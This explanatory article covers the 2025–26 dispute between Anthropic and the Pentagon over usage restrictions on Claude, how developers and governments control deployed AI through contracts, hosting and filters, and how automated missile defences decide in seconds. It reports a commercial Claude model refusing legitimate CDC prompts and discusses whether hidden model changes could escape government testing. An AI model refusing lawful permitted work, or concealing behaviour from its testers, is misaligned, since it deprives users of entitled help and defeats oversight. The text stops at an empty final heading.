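# Developer discretion and government command of AI systems in emergencies

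## The missile question and the dispute it came from

Private companies that sell AI systems to armed forces sometimes attach conditions to the sale. Developer discretion is a developer's power to decide which uses of its system to allow. Government command is a government's power to use, obtain, change or stop a system whatever the developer wants. The two came into conflict in the United States in the winter of 2025–26, when the Department of Defense and Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, failed to agree on terms for Claude's military use. The department, commonly called the Pentagon, has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.

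Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, led the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic. He brought emergencies into the dispute by asking Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, a hypothetical question: if missiles were flying at the United States and Claude could help stop them, would Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons prevent it from doing so?

### Rival accounts of the answer

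Albergotti (2026) first reported the exchange in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*. People familiar with the administration told him that Amodei had said the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic*, a defence official characterised the reply more casually, as "You could call us and we'd work it out".

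An Anthropic spokesman called the accusation "patently false" and told Albergotti that every version of the contract language the company had proposed would have allowed missile defence and similar uses. Other people familiar with Anthropic's view said that the company had offered a carve-out, a written exception that permits a named use under a general restriction.

The reports also differ on the date and the type of missile. Albergotti placed the exchange in early December 2025 and wrote of hypersonic missiles, while the official in the Inquirer placed it in January 2026 and spoke of an intercontinental ballistic missile. December has better support. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes a declaration in which Michael wrote that, at a negotiating meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon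 would have to call them "in real time" for an exception to one of their limits. People may be remembering more than one conversation, since the talks went on for months and Michael put several scenarios to the company.

Michael's other accounts do not quite match the declaration. In March 2026 he described the talks on a podcast, and SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reported his remarks. He said he raised a scenario in which the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, and Anthropic offered an exception. He then raised a swarm of drones, and the company offered an exception for that too. The commentary *Anthropic vs DoW 6* reproduces an online reply, apparently written by Michael, which says that 15 witnesses had heard Amodei say he "would consider an exception" for an attack that would kill millions.

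These answers would work differently during an attack. An exception already written into the contract takes no time. If the company would only consider an exception on the day, somebody would have to telephone, with only 90 seconds to do it. The podcast version is close to what Anthropic says it offered, and the declaration is close to what Anthropic denies.

The written evidence partly supports Anthropic. The district court had the emails and draft contract language that Michael and Amodei exchanged from 4 December onwards, and it found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over military operations beyond its usage policy. That finding concerns what the company proposed in writing, so it cannot settle what Amodei said in person in December. Whatever he said then, he told the Pentagon again on 24 February that it could use Claude to automate missile defence, according to Albergotti,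 but the dispute still got worse.

### Claude and the two restrictions

Claude is a large language model, a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. To train it, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the program while an automatic procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers until the program predicts that text well. Further training adjusts the numbers to favour the kind of answer the developer wants. If someone connects the finished model to other software, its output can also trigger actions, such as running a search or sending a command, and it can work through a long task with little human direction. Because its behaviour comes from training rather than from rules an engineer could read and check, it can respond in ways its makers never intended. The district court noted that this risk grows when a model acts with little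 or no supervision.

Claude Gov is Anthropic's set of models for national security users. The Pentagon has used it since March 2025 through partner companies' platforms. Its terms are looser than those for the public, and by January 2026 they allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Two usage restrictions stayed in the contract terms throughout, one forbidding mass surveillance of Americans and the other forbidding lethal autonomous warfare. The court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see what the Pentagon did with the model.

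In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave quite different reasons for the two restrictions. His objection to mass domestic surveillance is political. American agencies can already buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little by itself, but a powerful AI system can combine them into a picture of a person's whole life, and can do so for a very large number of people. Amodei argued that where this is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up with what AI can do. He supported the use of AI for lawful foreign intelligence.

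Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further human action once activated, was mostly about reliability, and he left open the possibility of dropping it later. He accepted partially autonomous weapons and wrote that even fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". But he argued that current AI systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and that the oversight such weapons would need does not exist yet. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted. Anthropic had never tested Claude for either of the forbidden uses, according to its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit.

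Some support for the point about reliability came from Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, even though he had led Project Maven, the military programme that Google left in 2018 after its employees protested. O'Brien (2026), in *Former General sees Pentagon painting 'bullseye' on Anthropic*, reported that Shanahan considered Anthropic's limits "reasonable" and thought large language models were not ready for national security settings, least of all for fully autonomous weapons.

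It is unclear whether the weapons restriction covered missile defense, and an explicit exception would have removed the doubt. An interceptor that picks out an incoming missile and destroys it by itself fits Amodei's description of a fully autonomous weapon. But destroying an unmanned missile in space is harder to call lethal autonomous warfare, which is the court's phrase for what the contract forbade. Michael made much the same point on the podcast, where he described such an autonomous response as low in risk.

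### From the agreement of July 2025 to the orders of February 2026

For most of 2025 the restrictions caused no visible trouble. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company to bring AI into its work. In August Michael took over the Pentagon's AI portfolio and began reviewing Anthropic's contracts, some of which dated from the Biden administration. He thought their terms were too restrictive.

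In the autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for giving its staff AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic that it must drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". This standard, also called "any lawful use", lets the government use a system for anything the law does not forbid. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two. Fortune's *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official* (2026) quotes Michael as saying that a company could not sell AI to the military and then stop the military from doing military things with it.

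On the podcast, Michael said the missile example was part of what led him to this standard. In his account, Anthropic kept granting exceptions, and he concluded that these were not enough because he could not predict every use of AI over the next 20 years. The district court dated the demand to the start of the GenAI.mil talks. If the court is right, the missile question may have been an argument for a demand the Pentagon had already made, but the dates are too imprecise to be sure.

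The demand became general policy on 9 January 2026, when Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, signed a memorandum that the Department of War (2026) issued as its AI strategy. He wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and gave his officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into any contract for AI services. Hegseth made no distinction between missile defence and office work, and the same memorandum covered a plan to give three million civilian and military staff access to AI models. He openly applied the logic of an emergency to ordinary purchasing. He told the department to weigh risks and other matters of judgement "as if we were at war", and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed "the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being the effort to make a model reliably follow human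 intentions.

Michael and Amodei kept exchanging drafts. In an email of 15 January, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's proposals came from its knowledge of how its models fail and were not meant to second-guess how the Pentagon conducts operations. Meanwhile, a second dispute had begun over the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Claude had played some part in the raid through Palantir, a defence software company. Albergotti reported that an Anthropic employee asked Palantir about it, and that a Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and alerted the Pentagon. Anthropic denied having expressed concern. The government did not dispute in court that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before it took any action against Anthropic, that the company did not object to Claude's use in the raid.

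Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. According to an account that the government also did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He added that the Pentagon had other suppliers, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He then set a deadline of 5:00 p.m. on 27 February (5:01 in most press reports) and named two possible consequences. The first was exclusion, a legal decision that bars a developer's products from government work. The Pentagon would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a statutory finding that the company called unprecedented for an American firm. The second was compulsion, a legal order that makes an unwilling developer supply or change a system. For this, Hegseth pointed to the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era law.

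Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to the request. He said the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that Claude was essential to it. He acknowledged that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier and offered to help with the switch.

The next afternoon, President Trump posted an order on social media telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted his own order directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and barring any company that did business with the military from doing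 any business with Anthropic. He accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

In August 2026 the court in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, but in September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation based on a different statute (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the judges to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

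### Who decides, when, and under what law

The two sides disagreed oddly little, on paper, about what the military should do with Claude at the time. Anthropic had accepted missile defence. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said on 26 February that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. O'Brien noted that neither Parnell nor other officials had explained in detail how they wanted to use the technology.

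The two sides agreed on less than it seemed. Parnell called mass surveillance illegal, but Amodei was worried about surveillance that is legal, and Michael later complained that Anthropic would not let the Pentagon "bulk-collect public information on people". On weapons, Michael said he needed a partner for autonomous systems because "someday it'll be real". So the restrictions did affect things the Pentagon wanted or expected to want. Neither side had changed its position on the general principle. A Pentagon official told Albergotti that "you can't lead tactical ops by exception". The Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer quoted Michael Horowitz, who oversaw AI weapons policy in the Biden administration, as saying that the Pentagon did not trust Anthropic to be a reliable supplier and that Anthropic worried about misuse of its technology.

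The dispute is about whether officials who answer for the country's defence, or the company that knows best how an AI system fails, should decide what a military may do with it. The missile question adds the problem of timing, because a decision that people can make in a contract months ahead may be impossible to make by telephone in 90 seconds. Writers at Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, objected that a defence secretary and a company's chief executive were haggling over rules that Congress should set. Congress had not set them, so the two sides relied on older statutes instead. This raises the question of whether those statutes let a government command a developer that refuses its terms, or shut the developer out for refusing.

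## The ways a developer or a government can control an AI system

Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting a veto over military decisions. Emil Michael detailed this accusation in a four-page memorandum of 2 March 2026, the Pentagon's main justification for calling the company a supply chain risk. The US District Court for the Northern District of California quoted his warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Michael also wrote that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors (secret means of access), and that the company had demanded a role in approving operational decisions.

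Each form of control would require a different kind of power. A company can build a hidden bias into a model only while it is making the model. It can switch a model off during a battle only if it controls the computers that run the model. An approval role requires only a contract and officials who keep to it.

The table lists the main powers of the developer and of the government. The times are rough estimates because they depend on the contract and on who has installed what.

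| Power | Who can use it | How fast | During an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage restriction | Developer, through the contract | Weeks or months to negotiate; minutes to waive, if someone answers | Works only if officials obey it |
| Trained refusal | Developer, while training the model | Takes effect in seconds; usually takes a new model to remove | Yes, but nobody can reliably lift it in time |
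| Filter that blocks requests | Whoever runs the filter | Takes effect in seconds; its operator can change it quickly | Yes |
| Update | Developer makes it; whoever runs the model installs it | Weeks or more for a new model, plus testing | Very unlikely |
| Hosting | Whoever runs the computers | Immediate | Yes |
| Withdrawal of service | Developer | Immediate if it hosts the model; otherwise it can only stop future supply | Only if it hosts the model |
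| Choosing another supplier | Government | Months, or minutes if a second system is ready | Only if a second system is ready |
| Demanding other terms | Government | Days to months | No |
| Ordering supply | Government, if a statute allows it | Days at least, and longer if the developer sues | Very unlikely |
| Ordering retraining | Government, if a statute allows it | Weeks or more, plus testing | No |
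| Running its own copy | Government, once it has the model | Immediate after installation | Yes |

### Powers that act through people and powers that act through software

A usage restriction works only if people follow it. If the Pentagon ignored one in an emergency, the developer could end the contract or sue, but only after the attack.

A developer can train a model to refuse certain kinds of request, and the refusal then works without anyone's cooperation. The developer chooses what the model should refuse months in advance, and the model declines those requests in the few seconds it takes to answer. The developer cannot remove this behaviour during a phone call, because it depends on the same billions of numerical parameters as the rest of the model's behaviour. A user can sometimes get round a refusal by rewording the request, but cannot rely on doing so within 90 seconds.

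Filters are easier to change than the model itself. A filter, often called a classifier, is a separate program that checks requests or answers and can block them. Whoever runs it can loosen it or turn it off and leave the model unchanged.

Hosting matters most for controlling a running system, since the host can usually change the filters, replace the model or cut off a customer. Developers use this power commercially. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

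Cutting off the Pentagon would be legally riskier than cutting off a commercial customer. Trope points out in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that the standard disputes clause in defence contracts requires a supplier to keep working until a dispute is resolved, which commercial contracts seldom do. A supplier that stopped anyway would probably be in breach, and officials would hold the stoppage against it when awarding later contracts. The clause gives the Pentagon a legal claim to continued service, but no physical means of keeping a system running if the company that hosts it turns it off.

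### What Anthropic could do to Claude Gov

Anthropic had few of these powers over Claude Gov. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov had only a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score and recorded it. It could not block prompts or affect answers, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

The district court found that Anthropic's part in deployment ended when it provided the model to the Pentagon or to one of its main contractors. After that, the company could not read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The deployed copy also did not change with use. Anthropic could not introduce new data into it, and so could not cause the "drift" that Michael had warned of, in which new data would make Claude worse. Unlike an ordinary software company, Anthropic could not send out a small correction.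 It had to train a new model, which the cloud providers and the Pentagon tested before the Pentagon approved it for operations.

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the appeals court in Washington, states that the company could influence the Pentagon's use of its models "only prior to operational deployment". Most of the evidence for this came from Anthropic, which is a reason for some caution, but the government had a strong interest in disproving it and offered no evidence against it. In May 2026 the Pentagon was still arguing that Anthropic might shut off its models at any time, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). By August, as the district court noted, government lawyers had backed away from the claim about backdoor access. They also conceded that Claude was in itself no riskier than any other AI model whose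 workings are a "black box".

If Pentagon staff had wanted to use Claude Gov against an incoming missile, Anthropic would have had no technical means to stop or help them. The telephone call in the missile question could only have given them permission. An official who went ahead without it would have risked a dispute over breach of contract, a minor concern compared with the missile. An exception in the contract would still have been useful, because an officer whose lawyers had said the use was forbidden might hesitate, and there would be no time for that.

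Anthropic did have control over the next model, and in court the government came to rely on this, arguing that the company could "preemptively and surreptitiously" change a model's behaviour before delivering it. The court observed that the Pentagon tests every new model and had not explained in its record why those tests would miss such a change. The reason may be that testers learn only how a model responds to the prompts they try, so they could miss a rare or well-hidden behaviour. That limit applies to any developer's model, though, including those the Pentagon chose to replace Claude.

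The phrase "purely contractual" therefore applies only to the two usage restrictions. Training still shaped what Claude Gov would and would not do. The appeals court gave this a lot of weight when it upheld the second designation, writing that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

### Refusals that nobody ordered

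Michael also described a more ordinary fear on the podcast in March. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that he was alarmed to hear that Anthropic had asked Palantir about the Venezuela raid. He worried that people could be left at risk if the software went down during the next such operation, or if "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened".

All of these failures can happen without anyone at Anthropic making a decision at the time. In 2025, for example, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using a commercial Claude model instead of Claude Gov, and the model refused some of its prompts. Government lawyers raised this repeatedly in the California case. The district court found no evidence that the CDC thought Anthropic had set the limits maliciously, or even carelessly. Once Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with its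 partners and the government to fix it, and nothing in the record indicated that the CDC was unhappy with the result.

The refusals could have come from the model's training or from a commercial filter. In both cases, a general precaution would have blocked a legitimate user. A question about how a disease spreads, for example, may come from an epidemiologist or from somebody who wants to spread it, and the model can judge only from the prompt and any other information it has about the user. A developer that makes its model more cautious about such questions will stop some dangerous users and also some public health staff.

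The incident supports the Pentagon on one point, that a model can obstruct lawful government work even when its developer wants to help. It is much weaker evidence that Anthropic would sabotage a military operation, which is what the designation was about. The CDC also had time to report the problem and wait for a solution, which a missile defence crew would not have.

The obvious remedy for bad refusals is to find them beforehand, and Claude Gov was partly an attempt to do this. Anthropic told the appeals court that it had trained Claude Gov to handle classified material better than commercial Claude, which may refuse to work with such material. The Pentagon could then test the model on prompts that imitated real tasks and send feedback. This should catch the common failures, but it cannot guarantee that a model will cooperate in situations nobody thought to test, which may well include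 a surprise attack.

Dropping the two usage restrictions would not have solved these problems. Even with "all lawful uses" in the contract, the Pentagon could have received a model that refused a lawful request at a bad moment.

### Starlink near Crimea

Elon Musk's decision about Starlink in 2022 is much closer to the veto that Hegseth described. Starlink is the satellite internet service of Musk's company SpaceX, and Ukraine's armed forces came to depend on it after Russia's full-scale invasion that February. SpaceX ran the network, so it could decide where Ukrainian terminals would work. In September, Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, but the drones lost their connection as they approached the coast.

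Walter Isaacson wrote in his biography *Elon Musk* (2023) that Musk had secretly told his engineers to turn off Starlink coverage within 100 kilometres of Crimea. Musk answered that there had been no coverage there to turn off. He said he had refused an emergency request to extend it to Sevastopol because SpaceX would have become complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson then corrected his account to say that the Ukrainians had believed coverage reached Crimea, and that Musk declined when they asked him to enable it for their attack. The Washington Post also corrected the extract it had published from the book.

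Musk decided at short notice whether the attack could have the connection it needed, based on his own judgement that it might start a much larger war. He did not cut off an attack that his company was already supporting. He later said that American sanctions prevented him from activating the service in Crimea without government approval, and that he would have obeyed an order from the president.

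The correction covers only Crimea. In July 2025 Reuters reported, citing three people familiar with the order, that Musk had told engineers to cut Starlink coverage in other areas, including parts of the Kherson region, during a Ukrainian counter-offensive in the autumn of 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If Reuters was right, Musk also used the stronger power, which Isaacson had wrongly said he used in Crimea.

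The US government later made its arrangements with SpaceX more formal. The Pentagon confirmed in June 2023 that it had a contract for Starlink service in Ukraine. SpaceX also developed Starshield, a version of Starlink for government customers, and Isaacson wrote that this let the government decide how to use the equipment it paid for. In September 2023 Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, said the military needed assurances that commercial systems would be available if it was going to rely on them in operations.

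Those contracts dealt with the right problem, since SpaceX could grant or refuse service during a battle. Anthropic could not have done the same with Claude Gov. Musk's example gives the Pentagon good reason to ask who runs a system and what that company must do in a war, but much less reason to object to a usage restriction on software the developer cannot access.

### The OpenAI and Google agreements

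OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reached its own classified agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. It accepted use of its models for "all lawful purposes" but kept more live control than Anthropic had. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only service with safety filters that OpenAI runs and updates. The company retains "full discretion" over those safeguards, and its security-cleared engineers help the government use the models.

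OpenAI also published the main restrictions. The Pentagon may not use the system to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, or to make other high-stakes decisions that those rules reserve for a person. An amendment of 2 March forbids intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers. Amodei had been particularly worried about such data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

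The weapons clause applies only where another rule already requires human control, and the Pentagon writes some of those rules itself. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. But in the published wording, the only dated weapons policy is a January 2023 directive, which the contract cites for its testing requirements. The clause on human control refers only to "Department policy", and a Pentagon lawyer could argue that this means whatever the policy is at the time.

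OpenAI relies on where the model is hosted as well as on these words. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself, called edge deployment, which a cloud-only agreement rules out. This argument is convincing for a drone that has to keep working after the enemy jams its radio link, but less so for a missile defence battery on the ground, which could have a reliable cable to a data centre.

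Cloud hosting also makes Michael's fear of an outage or an unwanted refusal more realistic than it was with Claude Gov. OpenAI's filters can stop a request, and a broken connection would stop every request. OpenAI does not claim any right to approve military operations, and it might never use its filters to obstruct one. But unlike Anthropic, it had the technical means to do so, and the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's terms on the same day it moved to exclude Anthropic.

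Google's agreement, which followed in April, favours the government more. Its full details are classified, and most of what is publicly known comes from a report by The Information, a technology news site, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*. The agreement allows use for "any lawful government purpose". Tom's Hardware reported that it includes a statement that the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But it gives Google no "right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*.

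Google must also "assist in adjusting its AI safety settings and filters at the government's request", according to 9to5Google. OpenAI has nearly the opposite arrangement, with discretion over its own safeguards. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, complained that Google "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". His reading seems fair on the published wording, because "should not" is weaker than "shall not", and a company with no right to object to a lawful use would find it hard to enforce either. More than 600 Google employees signed a letter to their chief executive as concern about the company's classified military work grew, according to eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable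 Damage'*.

It is less clear who hosts Google's models. The company's spokesperson spoke of providing API access, which means that a customer's software sends requests to a model and gets answers back. The model could be running on computers operated by Google, the Pentagon or a contractor. This affects how much the Pentagon gains from its right to have the filters changed, because its staff might change them during a crisis if they can do it themselves, but would be safer asking in advance if they have to go through Google.

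### What the government can do for itself

The government has plenty of power over its suppliers, but most of it is slow. Anthropic listed the ordinary tools in its brief. An agency can end a contract because that is in the government's interest or because the supplier broke its terms, or it can order changes within the contract's general scope. It can also negotiate the removal of a subcontractor, or decline to give new work to a company it does not consider responsible. These tools let the Pentagon get rid of a developer whose terms it dislikes, but they do not give it a working replacement.

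In early 2026 the Pentagon found that it depended heavily on one developer's model. Ma reported that until shortly before the break, Claude was the only AI model authorised for classified settings, and Michael admitted that it had become "deeply embedded" in the department. During the phase-out the military kept using Claude in the war with Iran, where AI was helping to identify possible targets. Michael said he wanted all the leading developers on the same terms "because I need redundancy".

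Having models from more than one company is a sensible way to prepare for an outage or for one company changing its mind. It also makes any single developer's restrictions less important, since the Pentagon can give a task that one developer forbids to another company's model. The second model has to be tested, connected and supplied with the right data before the attack begins. If several developers train their models to refuse similar requests, the backup may refuse as well.

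Compelling Anthropic to cooperate would not have helped the Pentagon much in the missile case either. An order to supply Claude would have secured later models and technical support, but the Pentagon already had a copy that Anthropic could not turn off. An order to retrain Claude, if such an order is lawful, would have required Anthropic's engineers to produce a new model and the Pentagon to test it. That could change how Claude responds in a future war, but not in one already under way.

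A government that wants to depend less on the developer can run its own copy of the system and acquire the right to change it. The Pentagon has been moving in this direction. Trope describes an August 2025 strategy guide in which it told its contracting officers how to obtain the intellectual property rights the military needs to modify and upgrade AI systems, in some cases without the original developer. The Pentagon had learned the importance of such rights from older weapons. In 2006, Congress's auditors found that the Army and the Air Force could not maintain some aircraft and vehicles as they wished because they had not bought the rights to the technical data.

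The Pentagon and its contractors had only partial control of Claude Gov. Anthropic could not reach their copy, but they still needed Anthropic to train a new version. If the military had the model's weights, the rights to alter them and enough skilled staff, it could remove an unwanted refusal itself. It would then have to find out what else the change had done to the model, and it might lack the developer's knowledge of how that model fails.

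## How automated defences decide in seconds

Long before language models existed, armed forces had to prepare for attacks that leave no time to ask anyone. In 1980 the US Navy began equipping its warships with Phalanx, a gun that can find an incoming missile and shoot at it without waiting for a person. Phalanx and later systems can act this fast because people make most decisions before the attack and leave only a few to the machine. How much people can still decide during the attack depends on how long it lasts.

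### How much time there is

A sea-skimming missile flies a few metres above the waves, where the curve of the earth hides it from a ship until it is close. Radar can first detect it at about 4.12 × (√r + √m) kilometres, where r and m are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. For a radar at 15 metres and a missile at 5 metres, this is about 25 km. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 83 seconds. At 800 metres per second, it takes 31 seconds.

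The crew cannot spend all of that time deciding, because their own interceptor needs time to reach the missile. Suppose they want to destroy it 10 km from the ship, which takes an interceptor averaging 900 metres per second 11 seconds to reach. The attacking missile flies from 25 km to 10 km in 50 seconds at the slower speed and 19 seconds at the faster one. The crew therefore have about 39 seconds to detect the missile, identify it and launch at the slower speed, and about 8 seconds at the faster one.

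Ballistic missiles, which rise on a rocket motor and then coast to their targets, usually allow more time. The times for them in this table are rough.

| Threat | Time available | Can a person decide on each shot? | Can anyone telephone the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea-skimming missile at 800 m/s | 31 seconds, about 8 of them before launch | Barely | No |
| Sea-skimming missile at 300 m/s | 83 seconds, about 39 of them before launch | Yes, if the crew are ready and face only a few missiles | No |
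| Ballistic missile fired from 300 km away | 4 to 5 minutes | Yes, unless many arrive together | No |
| Intercontinental missile, while its engines burn | 3 to 5 minutes | Perhaps, for a few missiles | No |
| Intercontinental missile, whole flight | About 30 minutes | Yes | Possibly, but nobody should rely on it |

A telephone call to the company would have to fit into only part of the half hour. The military needs some of that time to confirm that the attack is real and work out where the missiles are going, and interceptors have to leave the ground well before it runs out. The caller would also have to reach someone at the company with the authority to answer and the clearance to hear the question.

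Michael's 90 seconds must refer to either the last part of a missile's flight from China to the United States or a brief opportunity to use one kind of interceptor. A missile counts as hypersonic at five times the speed of sound, and at that speed it covers roughly 135 to 150 km in 90 seconds, far less than the whole journey. Satellites and radar could well have given a warning before then, although the target of a manoeuvring missile can remain unclear until late in its flight. Commanders could use the earlier minutes to choose a mode of operation, even if they had no time to approve each shot.

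### Phalanx

Phalanx defends a ship against missiles that have got past its other defences. According to the U.S. Navy, it is the only close-in weapon in service that can search, detect, evaluate, track, engage and assess the result by itself.

Phalanx's search radar detects an object, and a second radar tracks it, repeatedly measuring its distance, direction and speed so that the computer can predict its next position. The computer then classifies the object by how it moves, checking whether it is approaching, whether its speed is within set limits and whether it is on course to hit the ship. Phalanx does not send the radio query that other systems use to identify friendly aircraft.

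If several objects pass these tests, the computer has to rank them. A simple way is to divide each object's distance by its closing speed. A missile 20 km away at 800 metres per second will arrive in 25 seconds, while one 12 km away at 300 metres per second will take 40, so the more distant missile is more urgent.

The Phalanx gun can fire 75 rounds a second. The radar tracks both the bullets and the missile, and the computer uses the difference to correct the aim. It then assesses whether the target is destroyed, and either stops firing or turns to the next one. NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx* notes that a single mounting performs all these functions, including the order to cease fire, while many similar weapons depend on separate systems.

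The crew makes its main decisions beforehand: when to switch Phalanx to automatic, what speeds count as threatening, and in which directions the gun must not fire. Once it is in automatic mode, an operator can stop it from a control panel but has very little time. The gun is effective to roughly 1.5 km, which the slower missile crosses in five seconds and the faster one in less than two.

Slower targets leave more room for human judgement. *Last line of defense*, from Phalanx's manufacturer RTX, explains that the current version, Block 1B, has control stations where operators can visually track and identify a target before the gun engages it. This is useful against a small boat or a helicopter, which could easily be harmless.

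### Aegis

Aegis, the combat system on the US Navy's cruisers and destroyers, connects a powerful radar to computers and several kinds of missile. It defends other ships as well as its own. It goes through the same steps as Phalanx, but at much longer range and with more information. It can classify an aircraft or missile using its height, speed and course, its reply to the radio query, its radar emissions and reports from other ships.

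Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, describes four operating modes for Aegis in his book *Army of None* (2018). In Manual, people control the engagement most directly. In Semi-Auto, the computer works out how to hit the target and a person decides whether to fire. Auto SM automates more of the process but still needs a person to act before a missile leaves the ship. In Auto-Special, the system fires at anything that meets its criteria unless somebody stops it.

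Commanders set those criteria beforehand in rules the Navy calls doctrine statements, which combine several conditions. Under one such rule, the system might engage any unidentified object that is within a certain distance, below a certain height and approaching faster than a certain speed. A captain can prepare several statements for different situations, then activate the one that suits the threat.

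In Auto-Special, the captain decides beforehand what the rules are and whether to switch them on. The machine then determines whether an object fits the rules, which weapon to use and when to launch. The crew can break off an engagement from their consoles, and a separate fire inhibit switch prevents missiles from leaving the ship.

The choice of mode depends on the surroundings as much as on the speed of the attack. In the open ocean during a war, an object approaching at twice the speed of sound just above the water is almost certainly a missile. Near a busy civilian airport, a captain has good reason to keep a person in the decision and accept a slower response.

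### Patriot and Iron Dome

Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and shorter-range ballistic missiles. Its radar finds and tracks objects over a wide area, and its computer classifies each one, mainly by speed, height and path, as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or another type of threat. For a ballistic missile, the computer also estimates where it will land. It ranks the threats by what they endanger and how soon they will arrive.

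Operators can run Patriot in semi-automatic mode, where they approve each engagement, or in automatic mode, where the computer fires at targets that meet its criteria. Automatic mode makes most sense against ballistic missiles, because they arrive quickly and carry no crew. Aircraft are slower and might be friendly, so operators generally have more time and more reason to check.

Before an attack, commanders decide where to put the battery, what it should protect and which routes friendly aircraft will use. They also set a weapons control status for aircraft. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at any aircraft not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at aircraft identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold", only in self-defence or on a direct order. During an attack, an operator can order the system to hold fire, return it to semi-automatic mode or take the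 launchers out of readiness.

Israel's Iron Dome deals mostly with short-range rockets, and its most important decision is often not to fire. A rocket follows a predictable arc once its motor burns out, so a few seconds of radar tracking are enough to estimate where it will land. Without air resistance, a rocket 5 km up at the top of its arc, moving forward at 200 metres per second, would fall for about 32 seconds and land 6.4 km further on. An error of 5 metres per second in the measured speed would shift the predicted landing point by 160 metres.

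The computer compares the estimated landing point with a map of the places to protect. If the rocket is heading for an empty field, the computer leaves it alone. Otherwise, it calculates when to launch an interceptor and tracks whether the interception succeeds. People drew the map and decided how much risk to accept near its edges. Public accounts differ on whether a soldier normally approves each launch, but the crew can hold one back. They may have very little time, because the Israeli towns nearest Gaza have only about 15 seconds between siren and impact.

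Israel automates the siren more fully. Gopalaswamy and Dant write in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (2026) that a radar detection can set off a public warning within seconds without human involvement. The Israeli authorities wrote the rules in advance and rehearsed them against thousands of real launches. A mistake also does much less harm here, since a false alarm sends people to a shelter, while a wrongly launched interceptor could hit an airliner.

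### Narrow software and machine learning

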